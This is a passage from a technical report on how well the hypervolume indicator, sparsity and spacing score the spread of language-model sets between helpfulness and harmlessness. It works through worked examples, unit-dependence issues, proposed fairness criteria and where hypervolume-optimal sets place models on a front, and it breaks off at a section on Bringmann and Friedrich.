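# The hypervolume indicator as a score for the spread of AI models between safety and helpfulness

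## Model sets, trade-off fronts and how hypervolume is calculated

The hypervolume indicator gives a single score to a whole set of solutions to a problem with several competing objectives. With two objectives, the score is an area. Each solution is a point on a graph, with better scores up and to the right, and the area is the region between these points and a chosen corner down and to the left. A set with a larger area counts as better. Computer scientists have used the measure since the late 1990s to compare optimisation algorithms. Researchers who train large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) now also use it to compare sets of models that balance helpfulness against harmlessness in different ways. The sets with the largest hypervolume are often spread unevenly over the available trade-offs, so it is doubtful whether the indicator scores spread fairly.

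An objective is a quality with a numerical score, where higher is better. The letter h stands for helpfulness and s for harmlessness.

### Why a developer might offer several models

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) includes a request that shows the conflict between safety and helpfulness. A user asks what current, battery and wiring will reliably ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. Somebody preparing a Fourth of July display needs those figures, and so does somebody building a bomb. A flat refusal would keep them from both people. OpenAI's older model o3 treated the request as innocent and supplied the figures. GPT-5 withheld them, referred the user to the fire codes and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for the vendor.

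Better training can sometimes make a model both safer and more helpful. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Thinking improved on o3 in both respects, with helpfulness averaged over the safe answers only. The trade-off begins to matter when such gains run out. *EvoPref* (2026), which uses evolutionary search to produce large populations of aligned models, reports a correlation of −0.67 between helpfulness and harmlessness across those models, which is a rough measure of the trade-off. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search that keeps models for their different trade-offs will tend to produce a negative correlation by itself.

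Users also disagree about how to balance safety and helpfulness. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the training data. Two people may agree on which of two answers is more helpful and which is safer, but disagree on which is better because they weigh the two qualities differently. A single model trained on their combined judgments learns one compromise, which suits some users but not others.

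Developers already offer models with different trade-offs between safety and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists three levels of access: the default model with standard safeguards, the same model with more precise safeguards for vetted defenders, and a more permissive variant for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. In June 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

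Researchers usually express the choice as a *preference vector*, a list of weights that sum to one and represent how much each objective matters. For example, Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals such as deer, ducks, elk and bear. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

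### Three ways of making a model set

A *model set* is the collection of models, or settings of one adjustable model, that a method offers as different trade-offs. Nearly all the methods start from reward models, which are trained to score a response on a single objective.

The most direct method is to run training once per preference vector, rewarding the model for the weighted sum of the scores. The compute required grows with the number of vectors. Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs and about 102 GPU hours to cover eleven vectors with a seven-billion-parameter model.

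Merging takes less computation. A developer trains one specialist per objective and then averages the specialists' parameters in the proportions given by the preference vector, or mixes their predictions for each next word. Lee and colleagues trained two specialists in between 18 and 19 GPU hours. Nobody trains the models in between the specialists, so whether they are good compromises depends on how well averaging works.

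The last approach is to train a single model that takes the preference vector as an input. Zhong and colleagues feed the preference weights into small matrices added to each layer of the network. Lee and colleagues write them into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They report 8.95 GPU hours for their method, compared with 20.37 for Zhong and colleagues' method.

These methods are all scored the same way. Lee and colleagues, for example, vary the weight on harmlessness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, collect responses to the same test prompts at each setting, and average the reward-model scores. This gives eleven points (h, s), whether the responses come from eleven models or from one.

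### Dominance, the front and two special points

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model at (h, s) = (0.6, 0.7) dominates one at (0.5, 0.6). A model at (0.9, 0.3) is more helpful but less safe than the first, so neither dominates the other. The two are incomparable, and which is better depends on the user's preferences.

The *trade-off front*, or Pareto front, is the set of outcomes that no attainable outcome dominates. Any gain in helpfulness along the front reduces harmlessness. The true front for language models is unknown, so the front in a published plot normally consists of the undominated outcomes among those the compared methods produced.

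Two further points matter for hypervolume and are easily confused. The *nadir point* combines the worst score on each objective found along the front. With two objectives, these are the helpfulness of the safest model and the harmlessness of the most helpful one. For example, a front running from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.3) has its nadir at (0.2, 0.3). The front determines the nadir, but the analyst chooses the *reference point*, the low-scoring corner from which hypervolume is measured. The analyst may place it at the nadir or well below, and the choice can change which set of models has the larger hypervolume.

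### The calculation

Take a model set A and a reference point r. Each model a in A dominates a box of score space, with r at its lowest corner and a at its highest. The hypervolume is the volume of all these boxes together, with any overlap counted once:

HV(A, r) = volume of the union, over all a in A, of the boxes {b : r ≤ b ≤ a}

*The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) gives this definition for objectives to be minimised, and *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues, 2021) gives it for objectives to be maximised, as in this report. A model that ties with or falls below the reference point on any objective has a flat box or none, so it adds nothing to the hypervolume.

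With two objectives the union breaks up into rectangles. Discard any dominated models and number the rest from least to most helpful, so that h rises and s falls along the list. Write the reference point as (r_h, r_s) and set h₀ = r_h. Then

HV = (h₁ − h₀)(s₁ − r_s) + (h₂ − h₁)(s₂ − r_s) + … + (hₙ − hₙ₋₁)(sₙ − r_s)

This formula adapts the one by Auger, Bader and colleagues in *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator* to maximisation. Each term is the area of a vertical strip whose width is the helpfulness a model adds over the previous one and whose height is that model's harmlessness above the reference point.

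Take three models at (0.2, 0.9), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.3), with the reference point at (0, 0).

| Model (h, s) | Strip width | Strip height | Strip area | Area that only this model dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Whole set | | | 0.55 | 0.29 |

The hypervolume is 0.18 + 0.28 + 0.09 = 0.55. Slicing horizontally gives different strips with the same total (0.27 + 0.24 + 0.04), so a strip's area doesn't show how much its model matters. The last column shows this by listing each model's *hypervolume contribution*, the amount by which the score falls if that model is removed. Without the middle model, the set scores 0.18 + 0.21 = 0.39, so the middle model's contribution is 0.16. The three contributions sum to 0.29, and the remaining 0.26 is area that at least two of the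 models dominate.

A middle model's contribution has a simple form:

(hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁)(sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁)

The model at (0.6, 0.7) adds 0.4 × 0.4 of hypervolume that no other model covers, which is its lead in helpfulness over one neighbour multiplied by its lead in harmlessness over the other. Moving the model along the front between those neighbours changes only this product, as Auger and colleagues point out. So in a set with the largest possible hypervolume, every middle model must sit where its product is greatest. The formula contains no term for the distance between models, so any evenness in a high-scoring set is a side effect of maximising these products.

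A dominated model adds no area, but an undominated model above the reference point adds some, however close it is to its neighbours, unless another model has the same scores. A method that reports twenty settings therefore has an advantage over one that reports five on the same front, so a comparison of spread needs sets of equal size.

### Why the indicator became standard

Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele introduced the measure in 1998 in a comparison of evolutionary algorithms, which are search methods that improve a population of candidate solutions over many generations. They tested the algorithms on a version of the knapsack problem in which the aim is to choose items to pack, within weight limits, so as to maximise several kinds of profit at once. In *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, Zitzler and Thiele (1999) defined the measure under the name "size of the space covered", with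 the origin as the fixed corner, as in the example above. They warned that it might favour convex stretches of a front over concave ones and so overrate some solutions, and they paired it with a second measure to compensate. They also said they were interested in finding the front, not in an even distribution along it.

The indicator became standard because it agrees with dominance. One set dominates another if, for every model in the second, the first contains a model that is at least as good on all objectives, and the reverse does not hold. The dominating set then has the higher hypervolume, provided that the models lie strictly above the reference point. In *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) explain that the better set must contain at least one point that the other set does not cover, and that this point dominates some extra region.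 Many other scores lack this property. Zitzler and colleagues showed that the usual measures of diversity can give the better set a higher, lower or equal value. In 2020, Guerreiro and colleagues still counted strict agreement with dominance as unique to hypervolume and indicators built on it, and *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) lists the property among the reasons for the indicator's popularity.

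A dominating set always has the higher hypervolume, but a set can also score higher without dominating. A higher score therefore shows only that the other set does not dominate this one. Zitzler and colleagues proved that no finite list of scores, each calculated from one set at a time, can be used to determine in general whether one set dominates another.

Suppose two methods reach the same front and differ only in their spread, meaning where along the front they place their models. For set A to dominate set B, each model in B would need a model in A at least as good on both objectives. Nothing attainable dominates a point on the front, so that model in A would need exactly the same scores. A would then contain every point of B, and if the two sets are the same size, they are the same set. So when two different sets of equal size lie on one front, neither dominates the other, and the guarantee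 that made hypervolume popular does not apply.

Hypervolume ranks them all the same. Take a straight front, h + s = 1, with the reference point at (0, 0), and two sets of three models:

- a wide set at (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), with hypervolume 0.09 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.33
- a narrow set at (0.3, 0.7), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3), with hypervolume 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.37

Both sets have equal gaps and lie wholly on the front. The wide set scores lower, even though it includes models close to ideal for a hospital that wants extreme caution and for a vetted security team that wants almost none. Placing the reference point far enough below the front would reverse the order. The ranking depends on the geometry of the rectangles and the analyst's choice of reference point, and dominance doesn't affect it in either case.

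## What a good spread is, and what a fair score of it would require

On the straight front of the last example, hypervolume ranked the narrow set above the wide one. Whether that ranking is fair depends on what a good spread is, and researchers use the word "spread" loosely. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) describes hypervolume as a comprehensive measure of spread, homogeneity and convergence (closeness to the true front). *UMOEA/D* (2024), which presents an algorithm for finding evenly spaced solutions, calls hypervolume only a "coarse" measure of uniformity.

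### Four things that spread can mean

*Extent* is how far a model set reaches towards the ends of the front. *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (2023) gives a common measure of it, maximum spread, which is the square root of the sum, over all objectives, of the squared difference between the highest and lowest scores. *Evenness* is how equal the gaps between neighbouring models are. The *number of models* includes only distinct, undominated ones. *Dominance Move calculation using a MIP approach* (2020) lists these three qualities along with convergence.

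That list leaves out *coverage of what users ask for*, meaning how close each user's preferred trade-off is to the nearest model in the set. Zhong and colleagues point out that children need extremely safe assistants, while chemists know the hazards and put helpfulness first. A set can reach both ends of the front and still have no model that suits a group whose preference falls in between.

Take the front h + s = 1 again, with h from 0 to 1, and suppose that three groups of users want models at h = 0.30, 0.55 and 0.60. Each set below is strong on one quality and weak on the others.

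| Strong on | Helpfulness of the models | Range | Gaps | Number | Largest distance from a group to its nearest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | 0, 0.05, 1 | 1.00 | 0.05, 0.95 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Evenness | 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.02, 0.02 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Number | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 1 | 0.10 | six of 0.01, one of 0.04 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Coverage of users | 0.30, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25, 0.05 | 3 | 0 |

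### Sparsity and spacing

Researchers often report two other measures next to hypervolume, and lower values count as better on both. *Sparsity* is the average squared distance between neighbouring models a₁, …, aₙ:

Sparsity = (‖a₂ − a₁‖² + … + ‖aₙ − aₙ₋₁‖²) / (n − 1)

*Spacing*, which Schott introduced in 1995, is the standard deviation of d₁, …, dₙ, where dᵢ is the distance from model i to the model nearest to it. Definitions vary in detail. For example, Zhong and colleagues also divide sparsity by the number of objectives.

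An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

Sparsity = (average gap)² + variance of the gaps

Only the variance has to do with evenness. The average gap shrinks when a set covers less of the front or contains more models, so sparsity penalises extent and rewards number. Spacing takes no account of extent at all, and because it looks only at nearest neighbours it can also miss a large hole. Four sets on the straight front show this:

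| Helpfulness of the models | Sparsity | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 (the wide set) | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 (the narrow set) | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.99, 1 | 0.64 | 0 |

The models in the third set are nearly identical, yet it gets the best sparsity and a perfect spacing. The last set also gets a perfect spacing, despite a gap across 98% of the front. Of the four sets in the earlier table, the one that gives every group exactly what it wants ranks third on both measures, behind the two that are clustered near the helpful end.

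*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of collapse in agents trained to play three games, including Tetris and Snake. One type of agent took a preference vector as input, and two types ignored preferences. The researchers ran each agent on 30 batches of episodes and gave the preference-taking agent a different vector for each batch. Its sparsity ranged from 7.2 to 23.4 thousandths across the games, while the agents that ignored preferences scored between 0.0 and 0.6 thousandths. Lower sparsity is usually read as better, so these agents appeared to have the better fronts, even though a user could not have steered them.

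Papers still commonly treat lower sparsity as a sign of more uniform coverage, as Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) do in *LEMUR*. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), high sparsity indicates both more diverse solutions and gaps in coverage, so a high value could be good or bad.

Results for language models are just as hard to interpret. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests of helpfulness against harmlessness, the merging baseline had a much lower hypervolume than their method (519 against 840) but better sparsity (890 against 5,333) and spacing (90 against 276); lower is better for both. When they added conciseness as a third objective, their plot showed most of the baseline's outcomes clustered in one corner and their method's outcomes evenly distributed. The sparsity scores were consistent with the plot (212 for the baseline and 48 for their method), but the spacing scores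 were nearly equal (65.2 and 65.8).

Some authors take precautions. *FedPref* (2025) reports the number of solutions on the front to support its sparsity figures. *Merge and Guide* (2025), which applies both measures to language models, cautions that the figures are less convincing because evaluation takes too many resources to yield many solutions. Neither precaution would reveal a collapsed front, because detecting one requires a measure of extent.

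### Even in which units?

Sparsity and spacing are built from distances, so they depend on the units of the scores. Zhong and colleagues multiplied their reward models' outputs by 5 to match the scale of a published reward model. This made every sparsity 25 times as large and every spacing 5 times as large. A factor common to all objectives leaves the rankings alone, but a factor on a single objective can reverse them. Compare two pairs of models on a curved front:

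- the cautious pair, (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.8), has sparsity 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10
- the permissive pair, (0.8, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.3), has sparsity 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05

Doubling all the harmlessness scores changes the figures to 0.13 and 0.17. The cautious pair now has the better score, although no model has changed.

This kind of change does not affect rankings by hypervolume, as long as the analyst converts the reference point in the same way. If h becomes αh + β and s becomes γs + δ, with α and γ positive, every strip becomes α times as wide and γ times as high, so the hypervolume of every set is multiplied by the same factor, αγ.

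Non-linear changes of scale are more troublesome because they can make uneven gaps nearly even. Suppose harmlessness is the share of responses that are safe, and three models have shares of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. The gaps are 0.40 and 0.09. If we instead express each share p as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the same models score 0, 2.20 and 4.60, and the gaps are 2.20 and 2.40.

Both scales are reasonable. Out of a thousand responses, the first step cuts the unsafe ones from 500 to 100, and the second cuts them from 100 to 10. The steps are uneven if we count the unsafe responses removed (400 and 90), but closer in size if we compare ratios (fivefold and tenfold).

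Reward model scores are often on a log-odds scale. Adikari and colleagues, like many others, train their reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response with reward r₁ beats one with reward r₀ with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₀)). The log-odds of winning are then r₁ − r₀. Reward differences of 0, 2.20 and 4.60 correspond to winning 50%, 90% and 99% of comparisons, so a set that is evenly spaced in reward will be unevenly spaced in win rate.

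The choice of scale can also reverse a hypervolume ranking. For example, suppose the reference point is at zero helpfulness and a safe share of 0.50, and two sets both contain a permissive model at (0.9, 0.60). The first set adds a very safe model at (0.3, 0.99), and the second adds a more moderate one at (0.6, 0.90).

| | Hypervolume with shares | Hypervolume with log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Set with the very safe model | 0.207 | 1.62 |
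| Set with the moderate model | 0.270 | 1.44 |

Any strictly increasing change of scale preserves dominance, so hypervolume still agrees with dominance afterwards. But it can change how hypervolume ranks sets that don't dominate each other, and those are the rankings that matter for spread.

### Even weights, uneven outcomes

With two objectives, Zhong and colleagues use the same even grid of preference vectors as Lee and colleagues. Das and Dennis (1997) showed in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* that evenly spaced weights generally don't produce evenly spread models.

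This is because the model that maximises a weighted sum depends on the slope of the front. If the front is s = 1 − h² and w is the weight on helpfulness, the chosen model maximises w·h + (1 − w)·s. Setting the derivative to zero gives h = w / (2(1 − w)), up to the limit of h = 1. As w goes from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, h takes the values 0, 0.06, 0.13, 0.21, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.75. The four weights from 0.7 to 1 all give h = 1. Eleven evenly spaced weights therefore produce eight different models, with gaps in h that widen from 0.06 to 0.25. The spread is even worse on the straight front h + s = 1, where every weight above 0.5 gives the most helpful model and every weight below 0.5 gives the safest.

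The point that the weights select also depends on the units. If every harmlessness score is doubled, equal weights on the curved front select h = 0.25 instead of 0.50, so a request for "50% helpful" has no fixed meaning until someone sets the scales. Das and Dennis later published a method that does turn evenly distributed parameters into evenly distributed points, whatever the relative scales of the objectives.

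### Four requirements for a fair score

These failures suggest four requirements for a fair score of spread. They are working criteria, not an established standard.

1. The score favours no part of the front unless the analyst has said so.
2. A change of units leaves the ranking unchanged.
3. The ranking of two model sets doesn't depend on which other methods are in the comparison.
4. Users with different preferences count equally.

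A score may legitimately favour one region if somebody chose that region for a reason. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) recommends hypervolume especially for decision makers who prefer knee points, the bends in a front beyond which a small gain on one objective means a large loss on another. For those who prefer extreme solutions, it recommends a distant reference point. An analyst who picks a reference point out of habit also favours some region, but does not disclose that preference.

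A score of spread can't be stable under every change of units and still measure the gaps between models. Increasing changes of scale can give any undominated set of n models helpfulness scores of 1, 2, …, n and harmlessness scores of n, …, 2, 1, which is perfectly even. A score that was stable under all such changes could therefore use only the order of the models. The realistic requirement is that linear changes make no difference and that the analyst states and defends the choice of scale. Hypervolume can meet this requirement, but sparsity can do so only if the analyst first normalises the scores.

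Normalising creates its own problem, because the scale usually depends on the highest and lowest scores among all the methods compared. De las Heras Molins and colleagues normalise this way before calculating hypervolume and sparsity. Lee and colleagues set their reference point similarly, by taking the worst score that any method obtained on each objective and subtracting a tenth of the range.

Under Lee and colleagues' rule, adding a third method that nobody would use can reverse the order of the wide and narrow sets on the straight front. When only these two sets are compared, the reference point is (0.02, 0.02), and the narrow set scores 0.342 to the wide set's 0.294. Adding a method whose only model is a failure at (−0.1, −0.1) moves the reference point to (−0.2, −0.2), and the wide set then scores 0.73 to the narrow set's 0.69.

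Equal regard for users means that the score stays the same if two users swap the service they receive. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) include a symmetry axiom of this kind in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, for problems where several parties each have their own objectives, such as planning a drone route that has to suit both a regulator and a commercial operator. They add a stronger axiom that when two solution sets have the same total benefit, the one that divides it more equally must score higher.

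An average over parties satisfies symmetry but not this stronger axiom. In one of their examples, the first solution set gives both parties a hypervolume of 3.90, while the second gives one party 5.42 and the other 2.06. The averages are close, at 3.90 and 3.74, although the second set is far less equal. Equal regard as stated here is the weaker condition, and it leaves open whether a large gain for one user can make up for another's loss. To guard against such losses, Lee and colleagues also report each method's return at the preference it serves worst.

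### Should evenness be the standard?

The best argument for evenness applies when nobody knows what users want. Suppose a developer can place n models on a front of length L and wants to minimize the largest distance from any user to the nearest model. The best placement leaves gaps of L/n between neighboring models and L/(2n) at each end, so no user is further than L/(2n) from a model. With three models on a front of length 1, the best positions are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and the largest distance is about 0.17. Placing the models at 0, 0.5 and 1 raises it to 0.25, so the argument supports evenness but not covering the full extent of the front.

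Evenness also makes an adjustable model easier to use, because a small change in the setting then makes a small change in the model's behavior. *Merge and Guide* treats low sparsity as desirable for this reason.

The argument for equal gaps weakens once the developer knows something about demand. If most users want models in one region, equal gaps waste models elsewhere. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* adds that uniformity by itself may not be very useful, since decision makers typically don't want a uniform set that occupies a tiny area. Zhao and colleagues give a case in which a set that covers one party's front fairly uniformly gets a better average distance score than a set concentrated where the two parties' fronts meet, even though the second set is the one both parties could accept.

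Evenness also depends on the units. A developer who wants an even set must first decide whether going from 90% to 99% safe is a small step or a large one, and no formula for evenness can settle that. Evenness is a sensible default when the scale has a clear meaning and demand is unknown, but it depends too much on those two conditions to be a general standard. So hypervolume isn't unfair merely because the sets that maximise it are uneven. It would be unfair if it crowded the models into some part of the front for reasons unrelated to what users want, so judging its fairness requires knowing where it places them.

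## Where hypervolume places models on a two-objective front

If a developer knows the front and can put n models anywhere on it, a placement with the largest possible hypervolume is a *hypervolume-optimal set*. The technical name is an optimal μ-distribution, where μ is the number of models (n here). Auger and colleagues proved that every continuous front has at least one such set, and they derived a condition that the positions of its models must satisfy.

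### A condition on three neighbours

The rule depends on the front's *steepness*, m, which is how much harmlessness a model loses per unit of helpfulness gained. At steepness 2, a model that gains 0.01 in helpfulness loses about 0.02 in harmlessness.

The only area that changes when a middle model moves between its neighbours is its own rectangle, hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁ wide and sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁ high. Now shift the model a tiny distance d towards helpfulness. The rectangle gets wider by d, which adds an area of d(sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁). It also gets lower by mᵢd, which removes an area of mᵢd(hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁). If the gain were larger than the loss, the shift would raise the hypervolume, and if it were smaller, a shift the other way would. So in a hypervolume-optimal set the two must balance:

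sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁ = mᵢ(hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁)

The best position always lies strictly between the neighbours, because the rectangle has no area when the model coincides with either of them.

When the models are placed to maximize hypervolume, the height of each model's rectangle divided by its width equals the steepness of the front at that model. In the first worked example, the middle model at (0.6, 0.7) had a rectangle of 0.4 by 0.4, so its position is optimal only if the front has a steepness of 1 there.

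Given two neighbouring models, the condition gives the harmlessness of the next one, and so on along the front. Auger and colleagues point out that finding the best set of n models therefore means searching over two numbers instead of n. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a set can satisfy it at every middle model and still not have the largest hypervolume. For the first and last models, the reference point replaces the missing neighbour, so its position affects whether the set includes the ends of the front. Auger, Bader and Brockhoff showed in *Theoretically Investigating Optimal µ-Distributions for the Hypervolume Indicator* that the condition no longer applies with three objectives, because a model's own region is no longer a rectangle and can depend on every other model.

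### Straight fronts give equal gaps

On a straight front the steepness is the same everywhere, so the drop in harmlessness to the next model is sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁ = m(hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ). Put this into the condition and m cancels:

hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ = hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁

On a straight front, the models in the hypervolume-optimal set are evenly spaced, whatever the slope. Earlier proofs covered only a steepness of 1, and Auger and colleagues extended the result to every straight front. The spacing is even, for example, when each 0.1 gain in helpfulness lowers harmlessness by 0.9.

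The wide and narrow sets on the front h + s = 1 both satisfy this condition at their middle model, but they have different hypervolumes. The condition determines how models are spaced between the two outermost ones, but not how far apart those two should be.

### Curved fronts and the square-root rule

The models' positions on a curved front usually have no exact formula, but there is a good approximation for large sets. It is based on the region below the front that the set does not dominate. Between two neighbouring models whose helpfulness differs by g, this region is roughly a triangle with base g and height mg, where m is the steepness of the front there, so its area is ½mg².

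Now consider a short stretch of the front, of width w along the h axis, with k models spread over it. Each gap is w/k, so the missed area is about k × ½m(w/k)², or mw²/(2k). One more model in that stretch would reduce the missed area by about mw²/(2k²), which again is ½mg². If this saving were larger in one stretch than in another, the developer could raise the hypervolume by moving a model from the second stretch to the first. In the best set the saving is therefore the same everywhere, so mg² is constant and the gap g is proportional to 1/√m. The density of models along the h axis is then proportional to the square root of the steepness:

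density at h = √m(h) / (the integral of √m over the whole front)

Auger and colleagues derived this result more formally, though they call one step heuristic. They also tested it numerically by searching for the best positions of 10, 100 and 1,000 points on a front with the formula 1 − x². The distribution of the points quickly approached the predicted density.

A density along the h axis isn't yet a density along the curve, because a steep stretch packs a lot of curve into a small range of h. A small step along the axis covers √(1 + m²) times as much distance along the curve. Dividing by this factor gives

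density along the curve ∝ √m / √(1 + m²)

This is highest at m = 1, where gaining one unit of helpfulness means losing one unit of harmlessness. The table gives the size of each step between neighboring models, relative to the steps at m = 1.

| Steepness | Step in helpfulness | Step in harmlessness | Distance along the curve | Density along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 69% |
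| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.46 | 69% |
| 9 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 2.13 | 47% |

The step in helpfulness times the step in harmlessness is the same in every row. A hypervolume-optimal set therefore equalises this product, not the distance between models. It also treats the two objectives equally, since a steepness of 4 and a steepness of 1/4 give the same density.

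Rescaling an objective changes where on the front the peak at m = 1 falls, but not which models are optimal. Doubling every harmlessness score doubles the steepness everywhere, but it also doubles the hypervolume of every set, so the same models remain optimal. On the front s = 1 − h², the steepness is 2h, and the models look most crowded around h = 0.5. After the doubling, the same models look most crowded around h = 0.25. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* reports the same stability in numerical tests, in which one objective's range was 200 times as long in one case as in the other. Claims that hypervolume crowds models into a certain part of the front therefore depend partly on how the plot's axes are scaled.

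### Which of the older claims were right

Before this result, researchers disagreed about which part of a front hypervolume favours. Auger, Bader and colleagues, in *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization*, set the conflicting claims side by side:

- Zitzler and Thiele suspected a preference for convex stretches over concave ones.
- Deb and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the measure is "biased towards the boundary solutions".
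- Knowles and Corne observed in 2003 that sets with a high hypervolume seemed well distributed.
- Beume and colleagues argued in 2007 that hypervolume concentrates on knee points, that models are sparser at the ends, that only straight fronts allow equal spacing, and that the end models survive.

In large sets, the density of models at each point on the front depends on the slope there and not on whether the front bulges outwards or bends inwards, so the claim about convexity is wrong for these sets. If one front bulges outwards and another bends inwards, with the same slopes in reverse order, their models have the same density wherever the slopes match.

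The claim about boundaries fails as a general rule, because the formula contains no term for position. On the front s = 1 − h², for example, the density falls to zero at the safest end, where the steepness is 0, but is 89% of its peak at the most helpful end, where the steepness is 2.

Knowles and Corne's observation holds exactly for straight fronts and roughly for gently curved ones. As long as the steepness stays between 1/2 and 2, the density of models along the curve varies by about a tenth. On a front that is nearly flat at one end and nearly vertical at the other, the spacing can be very uneven.

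Beume and colleagues came closest to describing where hypervolume places models. Many fronts run from gentle to steep, with a knee where the steepness passes through 1, and the models are densest there. But the density depends on the steepness rather than the bend, so a change of units that moves the point of steepness 1 away from the knee moves the densest region too. Beume and colleagues were also right about straight fronts, but on some fronts the set with the highest hypervolume leaves out a model at one end.

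The crowding follows from the exchange rate between the two objectives, so it would be the same whether every user wanted the safest model or the most helpful one.

### What an uneven set gains

A preference for uneven sets matters in practice only if it changes rankings. We can measure its strength on the front s = 1 − h², with one model fixed at each end, (h, s) = (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the reference point at the nadir, (0, 0). The end models then add no hypervolume, so a single model between them contributes all of it, h(1 − h²). This is largest where the derivative, 1 − 3h², is zero, at h = 1/√3, or about 0.577.

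| Position of the middle model | h | Added area | Below the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume-optimal | 0.577 | 0.385 | – |
| Halfway along the curve | 0.611 | 0.383 | 0.5% |
| Halfway along the h axis | 0.500 | 0.375 | 2.6% |
| Badly off-centre | 0.300 | 0.273 | 29% |

Placing the model halfway along the curve gives the most even set, with a hypervolume half a percent below the maximum. Any position from h = 0.53 to h = 0.62 keeps the hypervolume within 1% of the maximum. Near the maximum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best position, so only a large gap between models lowers the hypervolume much.

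Small differences in quality outweigh this effect. Suppose a rival method produces the evenly spaced set, but with all three models 0.01 safer. Its hypervolume rises by 0.01, to 0.393, which beats the hypervolume-optimal set. So this kind of unevenness can decide a comparison only between methods that are otherwise almost tied. It can't explain a gap like the one between 519 and 840 that Zhong and colleagues reported for helpfulness and harmlessness, although a set that has collapsed into one corner could score that badly.

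This example also shows that the square-root rule is inexact for small sets. The rule puts half the models on either side of h = 0.63, where the steepness is 1.26, but the best single model is at h = 0.577, where the steepness is 1.15. On the inward-bending front s = (1 − h)², which has the same slopes in reverse order, the rule's midpoint again has a steepness of 1.26, but the best single model is at h = 1/3, where the steepness is 1.33. The direction of the bend therefore makes some difference when there are few models, so Zitzler and Thiele's suspicion had some basis.

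With three models between the fixed ends, the differences in hypervolume become even smaller. The table compares four placements on s = 1 − h². Its last column gives the largest shortfall that a user can face anywhere on the front. For a given trade-off, the shortfall is the smallest deficit on one objective among the models that match or beat that trade-off on the other.

| Placement | Helpfulness of the middle models | Hypervolume | Largest shortfall |
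|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume-optimal | 0.344, 0.596, 0.809 | 0.5394 | 0.130 |
| Equal gaps along the curve | 0.344, 0.611, 0.822 | 0.5391 | 0.139 |
| Equal steps in helpfulness | 0.250, 0.500, 0.750 | 0.5313 | 0.164 |
| Smallest possible shortfall | 0.373, 0.608, 0.812 | 0.5387 | 0.124 |

The even set now loses only 0.06% of the hypervolume. For very large sets, the formula for the missed area implies that equal gaps along this curve miss 2.8% more area than the best placement. But the missed area shrinks as models are added, so with twenty gaps the even set would score about 0.1% lower than the best placement.

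In the last column, the worst-served user falls 0.130 short with the uneven set and 0.139 short with the set that has equal gaps along the curve. Moving models towards the parts of the curve where both objectives change quickly can therefore serve users slightly better than equal spacing does.

### How close the models come to every trade-off

In *The Maximum Hypervolume Set Yields Near-optimal Approximation*, Bringmann and Friedrich (2010) developed this into a general defence of hypervolume. They asked whether, for a front of any shape, a hypervolume-optimal set contains a model close to every point on the front.

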